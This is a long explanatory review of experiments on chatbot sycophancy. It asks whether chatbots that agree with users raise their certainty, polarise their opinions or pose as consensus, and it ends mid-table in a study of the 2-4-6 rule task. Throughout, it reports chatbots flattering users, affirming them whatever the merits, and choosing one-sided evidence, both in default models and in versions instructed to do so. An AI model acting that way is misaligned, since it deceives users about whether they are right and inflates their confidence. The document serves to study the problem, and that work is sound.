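Disagreement may also give a chatbot authority. Cheng, Lam and colleagues also analysed messages from a three-week study in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle messages were slightly more common with the affirming chatbot (5.4%) than with the balanced one (4.4%), but they were just as common with the challenging one (5.5%). A chatbot that took a firm side, for or against the user, seems to have encouraged people to ask for more verdicts.

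People may see a chatbot as both a friendly peer and an expert, much as a patient can like a doctor and also defer to her. In the experiment with 520 people, those who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to treat it as an oracle.

### Does a chatbot's agreement sound like a majority?

A language model can be seen as a proxy for the public because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in that writing, the more likely a model is to accept it. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) calls such a model "an echo of the mass opinion", but also finds that models' answers on many social issues vary much less than real opinions do. So even a model that didn't adapt its answers to please the user would be an unreliable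 poll, because it might get the most common view right but leave out most of the disagreement.

Sycophancy makes a chatbot's opinion a worse proxy for other people's. Models often cleared both parties of wrongdoing in the retold Reddit quarrels, so a chatbot's assurance that a user did nothing wrong is weak evidence of how other people would judge them.

Users may still take a chatbot's agreement as a sign that most people agree with them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that chatbots encourage this by presenting replies as summaries of existing perspectives, which users can easily mistake for neutral reason or scientific consensus. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more than one voice, lists "manufactured consensus" among the risks of current designs. Both papers argue about what could happen. They draw on evidence about flattery, persuasion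 and the perception that algorithms are neutral, but none of it measures how many people users think agree with them.

Researchers have asked whether people feel more certain after a chatbot agrees with them, and whether they trust it, but no published study appears to have measured whether they also come to think that more people share their view. In the study of common sense, participants said both whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought other people would. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 of 22 expected others to. Chatbot studies could easily add a similar question by asking users, before and after a chat, what percentage of people share their view. If users became more sure that their view was correct but their estimate didn't rise, they would be treating the chatbot more like an expert than like the public.

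Such a study would also have to control what the chatbot says about other people. "You're right" and "many people would feel the same way" are both common reassurances, but only the second is a claim about consensus. If users raised their estimates of how many people agree with them only after the second, they would be believing what the chatbot told them about the majority. If they also did so after a plain "you're right", they would be inferring wider agreement from the chatbot's own agreement.

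## Do political discussions with an agreeing chatbot raise certainty or shift positions?

The most direct evidence on political discussions comes from Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They asked people where they stood and how sure they were before and after a short chat, so their experiments can show whether agreement changes positions, certainty or both.

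### Agreement and challenge on gun control

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. According to PsyPost, the researchers split them into four groups, three of which discussed gun control. One group talked to the default chatbot with no special instructions, another to a sycophantic version instructed to validate and affirm the participant's perspective, and the third to a challenging version instructed to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other views. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the chat, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were about it.

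The group that talked about pets shows how people's answers change when they spend a few minutes with a chatbot and answer the same questions twice. The effect of each political chatbot is the difference between its group and the pet group.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports effect sizes that appear to come from this first experiment. The sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28. These changes are modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, a certainty rating of 70 would rise to about 74 with the sycophantic chatbot.

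The researchers had expected the default chatbot to make people more extreme too, but they found no significant effect. GPT-4o may have sided with users less readily on gun control than in personal quarrels, or its effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

Iyer mentions only that the challenging chatbot reduced extremity, while Rathje and colleagues write in their abstract that challenging chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. The abstract is the better source because it is the researchers' own account. But it summarizes three experiments in one sentence, so certainty could still have held steady in one of them.

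The second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, also used Claude and Gemini and tested whether one-sided facts or validation caused the effects. According to the abstract, the overall pattern was the same in all three experiments, so the result is unlikely to be specific to gun control or one company's model. The researchers also kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly balanced, so the findings don't describe only one party's supporters.

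### People gave ground to chatbots they thought were biased

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. These perceptions were inaccurate, because each kind had instructions to lean one way, and Rathje and colleagues attribute the sycophantic chatbots' effect on attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts. Participants also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them when given the choice.

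Chatbots that challenged people's views still made them less extreme, though suspicion of bias may have weakened the effect. But people who can choose their own chatbot will tend to choose one that agrees with them, and will hardly notice that they have picked a side.

Challenging chatbots moderated some people's views, although research on social media has found that exposure to opposing opinions can make polarisation worse. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* suggests that the difference lies in the format. On social media, people passively encounter opposing posts, whereas in a conversation they have to answer an argument and can hear a reply to their own. If that is right, the results for challenging chatbots are weak evidence of what happens when an app merely displays an opposing view.

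### When every chatbot raises confidence

The results of Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, are harder to interpret. They recruited 200 Americans to discuss three statements: that social media companies should have stronger content moderation, that a four-day workweek should become the standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. Each person used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini for all three discussions. The default version had no extra instructions. The accuracy-first version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version affirmed the user before gently raising any concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version never contradicted the user.

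Before and after each discussion, participants rated their agreement with the statement and their confidence in their opinion, each on a five-point scale. Confidence rose by 0.382 points on average. The rise did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.298), so the study found no clear evidence that a chatbot meant to please people raises their confidence more than one meant to be accurate.

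The versions did differ in how often people lost confidence.

| Version of the chatbot | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy-first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

*Shares of discussions, from Naveed and Fain.*

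After adjusting for topic and starting answers, Naveed and Fain estimated that the odds of a fall in confidence were about five times higher with the accuracy-first version than with the default. This is compatible with the similar averages. If each fall was a single point, the extra falls would lower the average by only about 0.1, which is hard to detect given the variation between people.

The five-fold figure is also shaky. The study covered 597 discussions, or roughly 150 per version, so it compares about 20 falls in confidence with about 5. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.9 to 13.6. The test for any difference among the four versions narrowly missed the usual threshold once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes (p = 0.056). If agreement protects confidence, it is also odd that people lost confidence more often with the strongly sycophantic version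 than with the default. Differences this small could easily be chance, though perhaps some people found the constant agreement hollow.

Small differences between the chatbots could also help explain the similar averages. The default version was already agreeable. In benchmark tests with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The two sycophantic versions were least sycophantic on political statements, the closest of the three benchmark categories to the study's policy questions. Participants still noticed a difference in manner, rating the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default.

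### Why the missing control group matters

The interface in this study accepted only messages that added a reason, a question or some other contribution, so participants couldn't just write "I agree". Participants were also told to explain where they stood before ending the discussion, even if they hadn't changed their minds. Repeatedly stating an attitude tends to make people clearer about what they think, so participants could have become more confident by explaining their own views, whatever the chatbot replied.

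Someone who has never thought much about a four-day workweek might tick "agree" and "slightly confident". Over the next few minutes, they write that it would reduce burnout, that their sister's company tried it, and that hospitals would need an exception. They now know what they think and tick "moderately confident". The question, "How confident are you in your opinion now?", doesn't distinguish being sure what their opinion is from being sure it is correct, so the researchers can't tell which increased.

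*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of how well chatbots persuade people, also reports that confidence rose significantly in most scenarios. A conversation meant to change someone's opinion can therefore leave them more confident, perhaps in a new opinion. This is another reason not to assume that agreement caused a rise in confidence after a chat.

Naveed and Fain had no group that stated its views without a chatbot, so their study can't show how much of the 0.38-point rise in confidence came from the chatbots. If people typing their reasons into an empty box would also have gained 0.38 points, the chatbots added nothing. If they would have gained only 0.1, all four versions, including the accuracy-first one, raised confidence more than self-expression alone. If they would have gained 0.6, talking to a chatbot made the rise smaller.

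The control group in Rathje and colleagues' study answered the questions twice and talked to a chatbot about pets, but never had to put a view on gun control into words. Some of the 4.04-point rise in certainty may therefore come from expressing an opinion rather than hearing agreement. Expressing an opinion probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because people who talked to the challenging chatbot also discussed the issue and ended up less certain. Comparing the sycophantic and challenging groups gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of the chatbot's stance, but it can't show how much agreement raises certainty and how much challenge lowers it.

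In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, which took one side, took the other or had no assigned stance. The control group instead recorded a short audio message about their views, without AI. This comparison comes closer to separating the effect of the conversation from the effect of voicing an opinion, although recording a short message involves less talking than the conversations, which averaged ten minutes.

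| Study | Comparison group | Did the comparison group express a view on the issue? | Main outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | No | Extremity and certainty |
| Naveed and Fain | Default chatbot | Yes, to a chatbot | Opinion and confidence |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Audio recording without AI | Yes, to nobody | Opinion |

An experiment that combined the recording with the ratings of certainty would fill the gap. In the feminism study, which tracked opinions rather than certainty, sycophancy in a conversation was not associated with how far people's opinions moved. But nearly all of those conversations contained sycophancy, which left few without it for comparison. The researchers also didn't assign people to more or less sycophantic chatbots, so the result is weaker evidence against an effect than the same result from an experiment that did.

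### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic and challenging chatbots moved certainty in opposite directions, while Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in average confidence. But Naveed and Fain's study had only about 50 people per version, compared with about 270 per group in Rathje and colleagues' gun control experiment. A rise of 4.04 points on a 100-point scale is equivalent to about 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with three discussions per person, a study with 50 people per group would usually fail to detect an effect that small.

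The 0.38-point rise is almost 10% of the five-point scale's range, more than twice the 4% that the sycophantic chatbot added on gun control. But the newer study's figure is the whole change from before to after, while the gun control figure is the change minus that of the control group, which discussed pets, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots had a stronger effect in the newer study. If certainty also rose in the control group, the total rise among people with the sycophantic chatbot was larger than 4.04.

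The instructions also let the accuracy-first chatbot agree with a user whose reasoning was sound, while the challenging chatbot had to question beliefs whatever their merits. Someone with a well-argued case for banning single-use plastics might have had good reason to feel more confident after talking to the accuracy-first version. An average difference near zero could therefore include some people who had good reason to gain confidence and others who had good reason to lose it.

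### Did certainty move more than position?

On gun control, certainty rose by 4.04 points and extremity by 2.68, but this doesn't show that agreement mainly makes people surer of what they already think, because the two scales may differ in length. If people rate their support for gun control from 0 to 100, extremity is the distance from the neutral point of 50, so it can't exceed 50, while certainty can run from 0 to 100. Unless the researchers rescaled the extremity scores to match, extremity rose by 5.4% of its available range and certainty by only 4.0%, which would make the shift in extremity the larger one.

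Dividing by the range is still crude, because people rarely use a whole scale. A standardised effect divides the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation were 20 points for certainty and 13 for extremity, the effects would be 0.20 and 0.21, nearly identical. If both were 16, the effects would be 0.25 and 0.17, and certainty would show the larger effect. These standard deviations are only illustrative, but they show that the published point changes aren't enough to tell which moved more.

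Both effects appear to have been small. They would reach a standardized effect size of 0.5, usually called medium, only if the standard deviation were as low as about 8 points for certainty and 5 for extremity. Answers about gun control in a politically mixed sample are unlikely to vary so little.

Ceilings complicate the comparison further, because people who start at either end of the scale can't score as more extreme. If 40% of participants started there, an average rise of 2.68 points would mean a rise of about 4.5 among those who had room to move. Certainty has a ceiling too, and people with extreme attitudes tend to be the most certain, so both measures miss increases in the same people. The measure with more people at its maximum will seem to have changed less. Ceilings also make agreement look weaker than challenge, since someone at the top of the scale can still move down.

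The five-point scale that Naveed and Fain used for opinions is even coarser, with only three levels of extremity: neutral, agree or disagree, and strongly agree or disagree. Someone whose support for a plastics ban grew slightly stronger may tick "agree" both times and count as unchanged, although a finer scale would have detected the change.

The ceiling problem is severe in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 1,983 Americans each chose an issue and wrote a statement of their position. A language model summarised the statement, and participants corrected the summary if necessary, then rated how much they agreed with it. Next, they talked to a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Because people tend to agree with an accurate summary of their own opinion,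 an agreeing chatbot had little room to raise their ratings.

Participants' agreement with their own statements did not differ noticeably between the groups after the chats. Scores already near the top of the scale can explain why an agreeing chatbot didn't raise agreement, but not why a disagreeing one didn't lower it. People may resist backing away from a statement they have just written and approved, or up to four exchanges may be too few to change their position. The experiment also had no group without a political chat, and its main outcomes did not include certainty, so people could have become more or less sure of their statements without the researchers detecting it.

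People's estimates of what others think did change. Those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the opposing party saw that party as 11.3 points closer to their own position than those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party did. When their own party's chatbot disagreed with them, people saw their party as 5.4 points further away. So people can draw conclusions about a whole group from one chatbot, at least when it claims to belong to that group. ChatGPT doesn't claim to belong to a party when it agrees with someone about tariffs, so the result may not apply to it.

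An average change in agreement doesn't show whether people's views became more extreme. Naveed and Fain found that the accuracy-first chatbot moved people toward disagreeing with the discussion statements, by 0.36 points relative to the default. For someone who already opposed a plastics ban, moving toward disagreement means becoming more extreme rather than less convinced. Polarisation can also leave the average unchanged, as when one person goes from "agree" to "strongly agree" and another from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring whether each person moved further in the direction they already leaned.

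To find out whether certainty moves more than position, researchers would need to score both in this way for the same people, standardise the two changes and test the difference directly. A significant change in certainty and a nonsignificant change in position would not show that certainty moved more, because the two effects may be almost the same size but fall on either side of the significance threshold. Researchers could also report separate results for people who began near the middle of both scales and so had room to rise on either. The evidence from gun control discussions suggests that an agreeing chatbot can make people more certain and their positions somewhat more extreme.

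## Do ordinary chatbots push people further in the direction they already lean?

Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot with no special instructions did not make people's views on gun control significantly more extreme, although one instructed to agree with them did. People also ask chatbots about decisions, such as how to invest their savings or whether to take on extra work, and then act on the answers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested a wide range of such decisions. The chatbots mostly argued for what people were already inclined to do, yet people's choices ended up closer together than if they had decided alone.

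### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults online and gave each one ten decision tasks, drawn at random from a set of 30. The set came from an earlier study by other economists, so they couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out the tax on an income of $50,000. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how much to put into a stock fund, how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each, or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Most tasks could affect participants' pay.

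Participants read about each decision, answered two comprehension questions and clicked on the option they were leaning toward. Everyone made some decisions straight away, some after chatting with a default chatbot and some after chatting with a more sycophantic one. The chats lasted about three minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The default chatbot had instructions to be friendly and brief. The other had the same instructions plus one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each chat opened with a ready-made message that described the decision and the person's leaning, and about 86% of people sent it unedited.

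### How to measure polarisation

One task was a version of the dictator game. A participant has $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The researchers double whatever the participant sends, but there is a 10% chance that the stranger never gets it. Before deciding, participants say whether they lean toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".

As an invented example, suppose that without a chatbot, people who lean toward generosity send $1.80 on average and people who lean the other way send $0.80. Conlon and Schwardmann call the gap between the groups, here $1.00, polarisation. If a chatbot pushed people further in the direction they leaned, the averages might become $2.00 and $0.60, a gap of $1.40. If it pulled them back, the averages might become $1.69 and $0.90, a gap of $0.79. A chatbot that made both groups 20 cents more generous would leave polarisation unchanged.

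The change in polarisation is therefore the chat's effect on people who leaned toward the higher option minus its effect on people who leaned toward the lower one. In the second case, that is −$0.11 minus $0.10, or −$0.21. To combine dollars sent to strangers with tax estimates and hours of work, the researchers divided each result by the standard deviation of the choices people made in that task without a chatbot. If that standard deviation were $1.00 in the dictator game, polarisation would have fallen by 0.21 SD.

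Each participant made a given decision only once, so the experiment compares groups and can't show how far any one person moved.

### One-sided advice and less polarised choices

The default chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, identified the arguments the chatbots raised in about 10,000 conversations. Of the default chatbot's arguments, 62% supported the user's leaning and the rest opposed it. For the more sycophantic version, 77% were supporting. Research assistants checked a sample of 160 conversations, and Claude's labels matched theirs slightly more often than theirs matched each other's.

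Even so, polarisation fell by 0.22 SD after chats with the default chatbot. The two groups moved toward each other by about the same amount, closing roughly a fifth of the gap seen without a chat. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of these the change was significant at the 10% level. The gap grew significantly at that level in only one task, which was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one or two such increases would be expected by chance.

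The more sycophantic version removed most of this effect. Polarisation was 0.03 SD lower than without a chat, which is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval about −0.10 to 0.04 SD). Sycophancy therefore did affect people, since they moved less far from their leanings when the chatbot was more sycophantic. But it did not drive the two groups further apart than they would have been without a chatbot, and the confidence interval suggests that any polarising effect was probably small on average.

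The two models' results differed, however. With the more sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o still reduced polarisation by 0.12 SD, while GPT-5.2 increased it by 0.05 SD. That increase could easily be due to chance, but the newer model's result is less reassuring than the average across both models.

The 0.22 SD figure may also be too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who would certainly have cooperated can't move further in that direction, so any change in their choice, even a random one, looks like depolarisation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's ratings of how certain they were that a given option was best, the overall reduction was 0.13 SD.

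### Why agreement might moderate a choice

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this happens because people have usually already thought of the arguments for their own leaning, so opposing arguments are more likely to be new to them. Even if a chatbot mostly agrees with someone, its one objection can therefore influence them more than the agreement does.

Two of the conversations they reproduce show how this could happen. Both participants had $3 to divide between themselves and a group fund, and both leaned toward contributing little. The researchers would multiply the fund by 1.2 and split it between three people, so each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the person who gave it. The default chatbot explained this, but pointed out that everyone ends up with less if nobody contributes, and suggested a moderate amount. Its user contributed $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told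 the other participant that their past experience of ungenerous people was "a valuable guide", and that participant contributed nothing. Two conversations prove very little, and these people might have chosen the same amounts anyway.

The idea that people noticed the flattery and reacted against it doesn't explain the result well. If they had, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moved them further from their leanings, but it moved them less. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result well either, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer to decide.

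Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that the data editor of the *Financial Times* argued that chatbots tend to draw users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment. If both groups move toward the same expert answer, the gap between them shrinks.

But people could also move toward the same compromise. The default chatbot suggested contributing 40 to 50% to the group fund in one conversation, and an 80/20 split between savings and stocks in another. Suggestions like these would bring the groups closer together even if nobody learned anything. In the tasks with correct answers, people's errors shrank, so some of them probably learned something. In the other tasks, it's hard to tell whether the chatbot gave good advice or just tended to recommend the middle.

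### Certainty rose even as choices moderated

After each decision, participants rated how certain they were that it was best for them. In the dictator game, for example, they said how certain they were that the best amount to send was within 10 cents of what they had chosen. They also rated how certain they were about which side of a halfway line the best choice was on, and estimated how many other participants had chosen that side.

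| Change compared with no chat, in SD | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty about the choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap between the groups in certainty about which side is right | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
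| Gap between the groups in estimates of what others chose | −0.11 | 0.00 (not significant) |

*From Conlon and Schwardmann, adjusted for differences between people and tasks.*

The default chatbot made people more certain of their choices but moved those choices away from their initial leaning. Someone who leaned toward generosity might have sent $2.00 instead of $2.20 and felt more certain about it. So greater certainty after a chat with an agreeable chatbot doesn't show that the person has become more attached to their original view.

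Some of this certainty was probably justified. In one task, participants had to work out the average of 100 guesses at the weight of a bucket of sand, given that 25 people guessed 30 pounds on average and the other 75 guessed 70 pounds on average. The answer is 60 pounds, because the larger group counts for three times as much. A participant who reaches 60 after a chatbot explains the weighting is right to be more certain than one who guessed 50. Across the seven tasks with a correct answer, the default chatbot increased both accuracy and certainty on average, but this doesn't show that the people who became more certain were the ones who became more accurate.

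The more sycophantic chatbot's effect on certainty is harder to justify. It raised certainty at least as much as the default chatbot did, but its effect on accuracy was smaller and no longer significant after adjustment. In the tasks without a correct answer, it raised certainty clearly more than the default did. Conlon and Schwardmann treat the rise in certainty with the default chatbot as a sign that people found it informative. I think this is too generous, because the more sycophantic chatbot gave people more one-sided arguments and made them even more certain.

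It also polarised people's certainty but not their choices. People who leaned toward sending a substantial amount became surer that the right amount was above $1.50, and those who leaned the other way became surer that it was below. Both groups still sent about as much as they would have without a chat, so an experiment that recorded only choices would have missed the effect. The added certainty could be the start of hardening, but the researchers did not contact people again or present them with a counterargument.

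The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain without making them think that more participants had chosen as they did. Participants could earn a bonus for estimating other people's choices accurately. At least in these tasks, a chatbot's agreement seems to make people more certain for some reason other than believing that more people agree with them.

Unlike Naveed and Fain, Conlon and Schwardmann included a group who didn't talk to a chatbot, so they can show that chatting made people more certain than deciding alone. Putting the decision into words may account for some of the increase, but it can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, since people wrote about 80 words to each. The more sycophantic chatbot added about 0.07 SD of certainty in tasks without a correct answer.

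### What researchers expected, and what other models do

Conlon and Schwardmann also described their experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked them to predict the result. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the default chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected it to polarise choices if it was sycophantic. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would depolarise choices and that sycophancy would work against this.

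Most of the experts surveyed had read descriptions of all 30 tasks and expected sycophancy to matter for them. This helps answer the objection that nobody would have expected an effect in tasks like these. However, the 110 experts who went on to make predictions for individual tasks forecast only a small average increase in polarisation, of 0.08 SD.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether the default chatbot was unusually restrained by sending the experiment's 60 opening messages, two for each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but 35 of the 54 were less sycophantic than the default chatbot, and all of them were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy showed no clear upward trend among models released since 2024.

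This comparison covers only each model's first reply, and models may agree more as a conversation goes on. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used language models to simulate users with different political outlooks over several turns. The chatbots moved toward the simulated user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90% of conversations on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The audit didn't measure how real people respond, but it suggests that first replies on topics like savings accounts may understate how much a chatbot will agree several turns into a conversation about a topic like vaccines.

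### Would the result hold for views people care about?

One of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks was to divide $10 between milk and juice, a choice that matters little to most people's sense of who they are. The results may not carry over to someone who asks a chatbot whether they were a bad parent. That person has much more to lose by changing their mind, and may want reassurance more than information. Conlon and Schwardmann think their choice of tasks also has advantages, because social scientists have studied many of these decisions for decades and the tasks cover an unusually broad range. They found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

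That last reply is weaker than it sounds. In the moral tasks alone, the default chatbot reduced polarisation by 0.07 SD, with an equally large standard error, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small increase. The reduction is well established for the 30 tasks combined, but not for the moral ones, which are closest to what people worry about. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects in "identity-laden or ego-relevant domains", and cite the experiments on politics and personal conflicts as evidence that it might.

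The leanings were also new. Participants had read about the task a minute earlier and clicked on one of two buttons. A person who has opposed gun control for 20 years has friends who agree, a stock of arguments and a record of defending them, so one new consideration from a chatbot is unlikely to affect them as much. The participants' leanings were meaningful, since they predicted final choices in 29 of the 30 tasks, but a leaning can predict what someone does a few minutes later without being hard to change.

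The experiment suggests that heavy users are less susceptible than the average participant to being pushed further in the direction they already lean. After talking to the default chatbot, people who used AI at least weekly moved further away from their leanings than people who used it less (0.26 compared with 0.10 SD). The comparison is between different kinds of people, so it doesn't show that experience with chatbots protects anyone. Perhaps frequent users put more weight on what a chatbot tells them, including its objections.

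### Looking up political facts with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested sycophancy on subjects that people have strong feelings about. They asked UK residents to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after, participants rated how much they agreed with 16 statements on each topic, half of them true and half false.

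In the first trial, 1,147 people used either a chatbot or an internet search engine. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In a separate study of 1,711 people, some used ordinary GPT-4o and others used a version instructed to be persuasive or sycophantic. The sycophantic instructions listed the user's existing beliefs and told the chatbot to be "as sycophantic as possible" and to treat the user as an expert.

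Instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to what people came to believe. Luettgau and colleagues give a single estimate for both versions of 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.12. They had decided in advance to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends beyond that range, so the study rules out a large effect but not a small one. The participants were also looking up facts, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to flatter them than a conversation about their opinions would. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the study, notes in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that the study covered one country, one election and short sessions.

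The bigger problem for this question is that the study averaged everyone's answers. One false statement in the study was that violent crime had risen by more than 50% since 2010. If a deferential chatbot moved believers and doubters of this claim equally far in opposite directions, the average would hide both shifts.

Luettgau and colleagues measured what they called extremism, but they counted only people whose political views crossed the middle of the scale. Someone who went from 5 to 7 would count as unchanged. The researchers gave the sycophantic chatbot each user's answers to ten questions about their beliefs, so they should be able to compare those with the same person's answers afterwards and see whether people moved further in the direction they already leaned.

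## Is it the agreement or the one-sided evidence that raises confidence?

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, give an example of a sycophantic reply to a user who writes that driverless cars are risky. The chatbot answers "You are absolutely right", praises the user's thoughtfulness, says that many people share the concern, and adds that machines can struggle to predict what human drivers will do. If this user becomes more certain, the cause could be the agreement, the claim about other people or the argument about how machines drive. The difference matters because a chatbot could stop flattering users and still give them only the facts that support their side.

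### How much agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence only if the source would have been less likely to agree with someone who was wrong. Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure of something, and 60 of them are right. Each asks a candid friend, who agrees with 90% of those who are right (54 of 60) and 30% of those who are wrong (12 of 40). Of the 66 people who hear agreement, 54 are right, so each should now be 82% sure.

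Suppose 60 out of 100 people are right, and a sycophantic chatbot agrees with 95% of those who are right and 90% of those who are wrong. It then agrees with 57 people who are right and 36 who are wrong, so 61% of the people it agrees with are right. Since 60% of the whole group was right to begin with, the chatbot's agreement tells them almost nothing about whether they are right.

| Source | Agrees if the user is right | Agrees if the user is wrong | Justified certainty after one agreement | After three independent agreements |
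| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid friend | 90% | 30% | 82% | 98% |
| Sycophant | 95% | 90% | 61% | 64% |

Someone who mistakes a sycophant for a candid friend will be 98% sure after three agreements that justify only 64%. Even 64% is too high if all three come from one conversation, because a chatbot that has already agreed is likely to agree again, so the later replies aren't independent of the first. The sycophant's rare objections are stronger evidence than its agreement. It objects to 3 of the 60 people who are right and 4 of the 40 who are wrong, so an objection should lower someone's confidence from 60% to 43%.

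Some people mistake a chatbot's agreement for a sign that their argument is good. A 26-year-old participant told Sun and Wang that he thought the chatbot had agreed with him because of the quality of his argument, not because of its programming: "I think I was making good points".

Unlike a verdict, a true fact can be evidence even when it comes from a chatbot that would have agreed with anybody. For example, if a chatbot correctly tells someone that a tax takes a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones, that bears on whether the tax is fair. But the person may still reach the wrong conclusion if the chatbot had ten relevant facts to choose from and mentioned only the three that supported their view.

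### When the user's guess decides the evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modeled how this kind of selection affects a person who reasons perfectly but doesn't know about it. The person has seen a little evidence, considers several explanations possible and tells the chatbot one of them. An unbiased chatbot ignores what the person said and gives an example drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot gives an example that would be typical if the person's explanation were right. The person treats either example as a fair sample and updates their belief by the rules of probability.

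Suppose 100 managers are each 60% sure that working from home makes teams more productive, and the belief is true. As a result, 80% of case studies are success stories, whereas only 20% would be if working from home were harmful. Reading one success story should raise a manager's belief from 60% to 86%, and reading one failure should lower it from 60% to 27%.

An unbiased chatbot tells 80 of the managers a success story and 20 a failure, and their average belief in the truth rises from 60% to 74%. With a sycophantic chatbot, the story depends on what the manager said. If 60 managers say that working from home helps, 48 of them hear a success story. If the other 40 say that it hurts, only 8 of them do. That makes 56 success stories and 44 failures, and the average belief stays at 60%. Yet every manager's belief has changed, in most cases toward what they had said. As the chatbot keeps supplying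 examples that fit one guess, the manager becomes increasingly sure of it.

The average stays exactly the same only because Batista and Griffiths assume that people voice each explanation as often as they believe it. If all 100 managers had voiced the more likely explanation, the sycophantic chatbot would have told 80 of them success stories, just as the unbiased one did, and they would have learned the truth only because their first guess happened to be right. If that shared guess had been wrong, the chatbot's evidence would have moved them away from the truth together.

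Nobody in this model is vain or closed-minded, and the chatbot never tells anyone that they are right. Selected evidence is enough.

### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Those who suspected "even numbers going up by two" tended to propose sets such as 8-10-12, which fit their guess. The real rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so these sets fit it too, and people kept believing in a rule that was too narrow.

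In the new version, GPT-5.1 supplied the numbers, and the rule was that all three had to be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They guessed and rated again after each of two more sets from the chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

| Version | How it chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last guess |
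| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
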